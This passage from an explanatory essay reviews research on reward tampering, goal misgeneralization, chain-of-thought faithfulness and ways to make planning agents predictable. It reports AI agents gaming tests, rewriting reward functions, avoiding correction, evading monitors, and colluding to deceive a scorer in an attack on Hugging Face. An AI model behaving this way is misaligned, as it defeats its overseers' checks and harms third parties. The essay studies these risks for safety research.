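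| What the planner maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| Today's reward function, allowing for later changes in its own aims | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Today's reward function, ignoring such changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The cleaning robot shows how the last two differ. Suppose its program wrongly counts a child's four drawings as rubbish, and the owner is about to correct this. A robot that allows for the change predicts that after the correction it will leave the drawings on the floor every day. Its current program scores each of those days 4 points lower, so the robot avoids its owner. A robot that ignores the change plans as if it will always clear the drawings away, so it has no reason to avoid its owner. But it also has no reason to protect its program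 from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs should depend on whether protecting the program or being able to correct it matters more.

Model-free methods may differ in the same way. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning naturally ignores such changes, while some versions of SARSA take them into account. SARSA is a related method that updates a value using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one.

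The guarantee holds only if the reward function scores just the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition fails if, for example, other agents can read the reward function. The agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

Another design treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence of it. De Font-Reaulx similarly proposes that people's reward signals are only evidence of what they want. A robot of this kind would ask its owner early about the drawings, and would gain nothing by faking the evidence. But it might pester the owner for answers, or even use coercion to get them. If its designer misjudged how corrections relate to intentions, it might also dismiss a correction that was right.

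A robot that judges outcomes by its current reward function may still cover the camera if that function scores pictures. One remedy is to apply the function to the robot's beliefs about the room, since a robot that has covered the camera can still believe that the rubbish is there. The function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if they are patterns in a neural network.

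None of these designs makes a bad reward function good. If the program scores only what is on the floor, the robot could earn its reward by throwing the rubbish out of the window, without tampering with anything. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward function unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true one. They show that a substitute that leaves out whatever is hard to specify is usually hackable. For example, a robot that earns reward only for a clear floor may break a vase to get at the last piece of rubbish.

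### Desires that reward has trained

People plan, yet most of them do not spend their lives chasing reward signals. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains this by treating the brain as a planner with learned values. The brain learns to predict rewards by experiencing them, since it cannot evaluate imagined futures with its reward function directly, and these predictions act as its desires. A simple learning rule keeps adjusting them. If a plan had a desirability of 10 and the result brought a reward of −5, the rule makes whatever the person was thinking about less desirable. The brain as a whole learns from reward, but it plans for things like food and friends.

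Byrnes gives several reasons why the reward signal itself need not become the main desire. One is that once something predicts a reward, later predictors of the same reward tend to gain little value. For example, a child learns that sweets predict a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. Because the sweets already predict the reward, there is no prediction error to make the signals desirable. For the same reason, rats normally learn little about a new cue when an earlier one already predicts the reward, as in the dopamine experiments by Sharpe and colleagues. Byrnes expects people to have a weak drive for reward itself, which competes with their other desires.

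The account also fits what happens with addictive drugs. Someone who has never taken a drug judges whether to take it by values that the drug has not yet changed, and may refuse it. Once they take it, the reward changes those values. Everitt and colleagues mention a 1954 experiment in which rats that had already experienced brain stimulation kept pressing a button to stimulate their own brains until they forgot to eat and sleep.

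The theory is less informative about habits. Byrnes counts an irresistible craving for a cigarette as a desire and considers it almost true by definition that people choose the more desirable plan. This makes it hard to find behaviour that would count against the theory.

An agent that does not pursue reward isn't necessarily safe, because it may foresee that further learning will change its desires. Byrnes would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind gradually ceasing to love his children. He expects that such an artificial agent would, by default, sabotage its own learning process, much as the planner on the grid avoided the user.

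### The "Era of Experience" and its critics

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward function might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a harmful reward function when they saw signs of trouble.

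Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very powerful, but argues that the plan leaves alignment unsolved. Adjusting the combination does not help if every available combination would lead a powerful agent to do harm. For example, an agent could improve someone's fitness measurements by forcing them to exercise. A good reward function might also fail, because the planner chooses by learned values, which can differ from the true rewards in new situations. Experience would correct the values afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already escaped or edited its reward function. A capable planner could also hide bad behaviour because it predicts that people will correct it.

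Some readers replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to make agents more capable. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to work for a while, then fail once agents can plan around it. Another reader thought that a clever enough agent would trace its reward from the button to the wire behind it, and eventually to its own reward circuit. This reader thought people resist this because evolution, rather than their own learning, made them care about the outside world. Byrnes answered that an agent could understand the wire without wanting to short-circuit it, because it would judge that plan by its present values, which favour the button.

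This answer is convincing for an agent that has never tried the wire, but it offers little protection if the agent tries it by accident. Byrnes gives examples, but no proof, for the claim that every available reward function would lead to harm, and thinks a safe one probably exists. The argument applies less well to language models, which begin by imitating human text. Byrnes accepts that their apparent kindness is more likely to be genuine.

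### What trained agents have done

By 2025, some language models were cheating on programming tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, sometimes passed tests by writing the expected answers into its code instead of computing them. Developers call this reward hacking, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out that the term covers two things: training that reinforces unwanted behaviour because it scores highly, and a model cheating on a task it was given. The two often occur together, but a model can also cheat after training, when it receives no reward.

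In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner argues that such a model has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which is different from valuing the reward signal for its own sake. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment that led Claude through increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which supports Turner's view. But the model did occasionally rewrite the function, even though its training had not rewarded it for doing so.

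Turner's 2022 argument depended on an agent developing other values before it learned about reward. A language model, however, has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

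A reply to that essay suggests that a model such as OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests counts as solving it. Such a model might have no interest in its reward circuit and still be dangerous for reasons similar to those that apply to a model that seeks reward. For safety, that possibility matters more than whether the model values the reward number itself.

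The most extensive evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours the agents had a general way to produce answers that would pass, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore worked together on ways to deceive or alter the scorer, which led to the attack.

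METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get around.

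The agents had inferred the check from a research paper about the evaluation, but it did not exist, so they were planning with a wrong model of the scorer. Stored values alone could not explain their response, because the check had never rewarded or penalised anything they did.

The agents pursued something close to a passing score, but this may not have been reward. An evaluation can measure an agent without training it, so the score may never have been used to change them. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI …* (2026) calls such behaviour "score-seeking" and distinguishes it from hiding misaligned aims throughout development for some long-term purpose. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. However, some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances,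 so they were risking little.

The evidence about motives is limited. Written reasoning may not reveal what causes an agent's behaviour, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sorts incidents by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it did to conceal this. Neither scale measures what the agent was trying to achieve, and METR has since called for investigations of motives.

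Turner defines a reward-seeking agent as one that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Researchers could test for this preference much as they do in outcome devaluation, by switching off the scoring, telling the agent, and seeing whether it still does the job properly. They would have to make sure the agent believed them, because the agents in July worked for days to get around a check that didn't exist.

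## Is a planning agent easier or harder to predict?

An observer can predict an agent in three ways: by assuming it will do what it did before in similar situations, by working out what would best serve its goal given its beliefs, or by examining the internal values and calculations that produce its choices. The second method requires knowing the agent's beliefs. The attack on Hugging Face depended on a false belief about the scorer, so an observer who knew the agents' tasks but not that belief would have had little reason to expect it. How well each method works depends on whether the agent plans and on how much its circumstances have changed.

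### One delivery robot, three changes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. It receives a reward of 20 for each delivery and loses 1 for every minute on the road. Main Street takes 10 minutes and River Road takes 15, so the routes yield rewards of 10 and 5 respectively. One version of the robot has learned these values from experience, with a learning rate of 0.2, and stored them. The other has a map and calculates them before each trip. Both take Main Street every day, and an observer could predict this in any of the three ways.

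Then builders close Main Street halfway along. Driving to the barrier and back takes ten minutes and delivers nothing, for a total of −10. The robot with stored values still goes there at first. Its value for Main Street falls from 10 to 6 after one wasted trip and to 2.8 after two, so it switches to River Road on the third. If its designers froze its values after training, it never switches, and an observer can correctly predict that it will keep repeating the failed trip. The planner takes River Road on the first day if a traffic feed has reported the closure. Otherwise it drives to the barrier once and then corrects its map. To predict the planner's route, an observer needs to know what its map shows as well as what its goal is.

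Suppose instead that the road stays open, but the owner adds a penalty of 12 for driving past the school on Main Street. That route is now worth −2. A planner with the new reward function changes route at once. The model-free robot, like a rat that fails an outcome devaluation test, passes the school three more times before changing route.

The last change keeps the original rewards, but an update adds the hospital grounds to both robots' surroundings and to the planner's map. A lane meant only for ambulances cuts the trip to 6 minutes, making the trip worth 14. The planner takes the lane that morning because its reward function doesn't penalize doing so. The robot with stored values could find the lane only by random exploration. If its value for the lane starts at 0, it needs six accidental visits before that value exceeds 10. Those visits would appear in its trip log, giving the owner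 some warning.

The planner did exactly what its goal and map implied, and an owner who had searched the same map could have predicted it. But repeating the planner's search becomes impossible when the planner searches much better than the observer. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. Predicting only the outcome is enough if any route to the goal is acceptable, but not if the route could block an ambulance.

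An inspector can read two numbers inside the first robot and tell which route it will take next, and even on which trip it will switch. Those numbers contain no information about streets the robot has never tried. The planner takes more work to inspect, but the inspector can check before it leaves whether its map includes the lane and whether its reward function penalises using it.

### People tend to expect plans

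People usually use others' goals to predict what they will do, even when habit might be a better guide. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest way home either two or eight times. When a new shortcut opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips expected the commuter to use it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. Real travellers may be less flexible. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions. In another version of the commuter experiment, 33 people estimated how likely the commuter was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days of commuting. When the instructions did not mention habits, the number of days made no significant difference to the estimates.

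People expected habits more readily with doorknobs. In one story, a new employee hears that his office doorknob jams if he turns it counter-clockwise. On a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise), predictions of which way he would turn it averaged 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In a later experiment, where his habit was to turn doorknobs counter-clockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. So people have a rough theory of when habits take over, but they don't always apply it. An owner who thinks of a delivery robot the way people thought of the commuter will expect it to avoid a closed road even if it has no map.

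Often the observer does not know the goal and has to infer it. Geffner describes a way to do this with a planner. For each possible goal G, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the moves the observer has seen, c⁺(G), and of the cheapest plan that does not, c⁻(G). The larger the difference

Δ(G) = c⁻(G) − c⁺(G)

the better that goal explains the moves. Suppose the robot sets off along River Road. If it is going to the clinic, this costs 15 minutes instead of 10, so Δ is −5. If it is going to the harbour, which is 8 minutes away by River Road and 20 by any other route, Δ is 12. The observer should therefore bet on the harbour, unless the robot hardly ever goes there. But the method assumes that the agent plans efficiently. A robot that learned to take River Road during the closure, and has not tried Main Street since, would mislead it.

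### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An observer can be sure of an agent's goal and still be wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines agents that keep their abilities in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. In its best-known example, an agent learned to run and jump through the levels of a video game to reach a coin, which was always at the far end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but headed for the end of the level. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, so an observer could not have determined from the agent's record which of the two goals it had learned.

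*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization formally. Let R be the true reward function. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent behaves as if it were maximising another reward function, R′, in both the training environments and the new ones, but this also maximises R only in the training environments. For the delivery robot, R might reward parcels that reach the clinic, and R′ parcels that reach the blue sign by its door. If the clinic moves but the sign stays, the robot will skilfully deliver medicine to the old, empty building.

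*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, in which an agent becomes incompetent in new conditions, like the robot at the barrier. A better world model should make a planner less likely to fail in that way. But if the planner has learned a biased idea of what earns reward, a better world model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently. With a better map, for example, the robot would find a way to the blue sign even when roads were closed.

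A planner is less likely to make this error if someone wrote down and checked its reward function, although that function may still be wrong. The risk is greater for planners that learn their rewards or values from experience. Agents without a built-in model can also make the error, as the agent in the coin game did.

### Does having a goal require a model?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, counts an agent as misgeneralizing if it could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. The agent does not need to represent its goal internally. Shah took a similar position in a 2020 forum debate about whether being goal-directed amounts to being model-based.

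The debate began with a post. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* notes that a standard textbook on reinforcement learning matches model-based learning with what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and asks whether Shah meant the same thing by "goal-directed". Shah had suggested that an agent is goal-directed if there is some goal that lets an observer predict its behaviour in new circumstances, by working out what would best achieve that goal. He had also compared two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for the best move and the other looks it up in a giant table, and intuitively only the first is pursuing a goal. The post says this looks very much like the difference between model-based and model-free agents.

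Shah agreed that planners are usually goal-directed, but argued that powerful model-free systems are too. His examples included AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play complex video games, and AlphaZero without its search. He considered goal-directedness a matter of degree and thought an agent might have some without any model, such as one that solves many mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. The post's author replied that this might be true if a programmer had supplied the rule, but that an agent that learned the rule would presumably have inferred it from a model of mazes. Another participant argued that whether something is an agent depends on how well we can describe it as one, not on the concepts its programmers used.

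For prediction, Shah's definition is more useful than the equation in the post's title because it concerns what an observer can foresee. A model still matters because it affects how far such predictions hold. If the maze's goal is inside a separate island of walls, the right-hand agent can circle forever, while a planner with a map reaches it. An observer who knew only that both agents wanted to reach the goal would wrongly expect the right-hand agent to get there. The observer also can't tell from the training method which kind of agent it is, since the Sokoban player learned to plan through model-free training.

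### Can an observer read the plan?

Geffner describes model-free learners as black boxes and model-based solvers as transparent, and argues that explanation and accountability require models. The argument is convincing for the planners Geffner has in mind, which work from descriptions people wrote in a formal language. An inspector can read such a description, run the planner and check every step of the result.

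Even these planners have an opaque part. To decide where to search first, many of them solve an easier version of the problem in which nothing that becomes true ever stops being true. In that version, a robot that drives to the clinic is also still at the depot. The planners use the length of the easy solution as a rough estimate of how far away the real goal is. Geffner points out that this simplified world looks nothing like the real one, so the estimates make little sense to anyone reasoning about the actual problem. An inspector can therefore check the plan more easily than explain why the planner found that plan rather than another.

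Learned models are harder to read. MuZero and Dreamer predict compressed states, which are lists of numbers that no designer chose. An inspector might see that a route has a predicted value of 14 but not that it uses the ambulance lane. Recovering a world model from a general agent's choices still does not show what the agent will pursue when nobody sets it a goal.

Agents built on language models may avoid the problem, because they often write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, in ordinary language. If an agent writes that it will take the ambulance lane because it is quicker, anyone can read this and stop the agent. But this works only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that the agent writes down what actually drives its choice.

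### How faithful is written reasoning?

The usual test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, it evidently influenced the model, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), found lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 acknowledging hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

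Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of them. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

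Planted hints test only one kind of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were not entirely faithful on ordinary questions either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "reasoning theater", in which measurements of a model's internal activity suggested that it had settled on an answer early, though it kept writing as if undecided.

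*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a more useful test for prediction, counting reasoning as faithful if it correctly implies what the model will do when the case changes. If a delivery agent writes that it chose River Road because of the school, it should go back to Main Street during the school holidays. If it doesn't, its explanation didn't help predict its behaviour, even if it sounded sensible.

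The newest models' reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

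OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to. It saw no evidence that the models hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

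An agent's chain of thought can give useful warning even when it is imperfect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI believes its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the system had been running.

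Conversely, faithful reasoning is little help to a reader who cannot judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a model to look for security flaws in computer code. When they removed a pattern in its activity linked to identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something that affected the answer. Three other language models then graded the analysis, given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. Their joint grade was right 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time.

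### Designing for predictability

If an agent's reasoning is hard to read, a designer can check its plans instead. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the agent's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that must prove that the agent will meet the specification, or put a limit on the probability that it won't. The agent's reasoning can remain opaque because the proof concerns what the agent does. If the specification forbids delaying an ambulance, the verifier can reject the robot's shortcut even though nobody had thought of the lane.

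However, the proof is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the model leaves out that ambulances use the lane, the verifier can produce a valid proof that a dangerous plan is safe. For a delivery robot, engineers could probably write and test an adequate model. For an agent that negotiates contracts or posts online, the model would have to predict how people react, and the specification would have to define harm.

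In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed separating prediction from action. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model but no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It could also act as a guard for another agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. With a limit of 1%, for example, it would allow River Road at 0.2% and block the ambulance lane at 5%. But a person or program could make the predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would bring about some result and then taking that action. The guard would also need to be accurate about unusual plans, for which it has the least evidence.

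A simpler approach is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. With three options at each junction, there are only 81 routes of four steps, which a person could check by hand. But a robot that plans only four steps ahead may not find that River Road leads to the clinic. Designers can solve this as AlphaZero does, by using stored values for the positions where the search stops. The agent's long-term aims then depend on those values, which may be harder to inspect than a long plan would have been.

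### Rules that planning may not override

Designers could also forbid some actions outright, whatever the planner predicts. People seem to have similar prohibitions. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) uses model-free and model-based control to explain a puzzle about moral judgment. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, most people would divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but only a small minority would push someone in front of it to save the five.

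Cushman proposes that a model-based system compares the outcomes, one death against five, and favours acting in both cases. A model-free system gives pushing a negative value because pushing people has usually led to distress or punishment, while flipping a switch has no such history. The same idea could explain why people judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. Adopting "harm this person" as a step in a plan is a kind of mental action, and it could have a negative value because it has usually led to bad results.

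Some of the evidence comes from harmless actions. People who pretended to shoot someone with a fake gun knew that nobody would be hurt, but they had a stronger physical stress response than people who only watched. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, made a similar proposal that also included a Pavlovian system. More direct evidence comes from *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, which found that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also learned in a more model-free way when their choices could hurt someone else. This support is limited because the correlation was 0.37 in only 36 people.

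A learned aversion differs from a designer's fixed rule in several ways. For one, it can be outweighed, while a fixed rule gives the same answer however many people are on the track. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a stored value of −10 for pushing and to the net number of lives saved. With five people on the track, pushing scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 4 = −3, so they refuse. With twenty, it scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 19 = 4.5, so they push.

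People's reliance on moral rules also changes with experience. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 realistic dilemmas and told them how each decision turned out. When breaking the rule for a greater benefit always ended well, the share who chose to do so rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. When following the rule always ended well, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Based on computer models of their choices, many people seem to have learned how far to trust rules in general, not just which actions to avoid. An agent that learned its prohibitions this way could also learn to ignore them if violating them repeatedly turned out well.

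Cushman acknowledges that some moral rules don't come from model-free learning. The aversion to incest between siblings seems to be partly innate, and people teach each other explicit rules, such as bans on lying or eating pork, which they often apply through deliberate thought. A prohibition written by a designer is more like these rules than like a habit. Cushman suggests that model-free learning may still influence when people apply an explicit rule, but a designer can make an agent apply its rule every time.

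Cushman's account suggests that written rules share a weakness with learned aversions. Both respond to a type of action, so an unusual way of causing the same harm can escape them, as the switch does. If a rule keeps the delivery robot out of the ambulance lane, its planner may send it across the hospital's helicopter pad instead because that route is almost as quick. A rule against delaying emergency care would cover both routes, but the robot would have to predict the effects of its route, so its compliance would be only as reliable as its world model. The narrow rule is much easier to check. An inspector can be sure that the robot will stay out of the lane, but it will do so even when the lane is the only way to get blood to the clinic in time.
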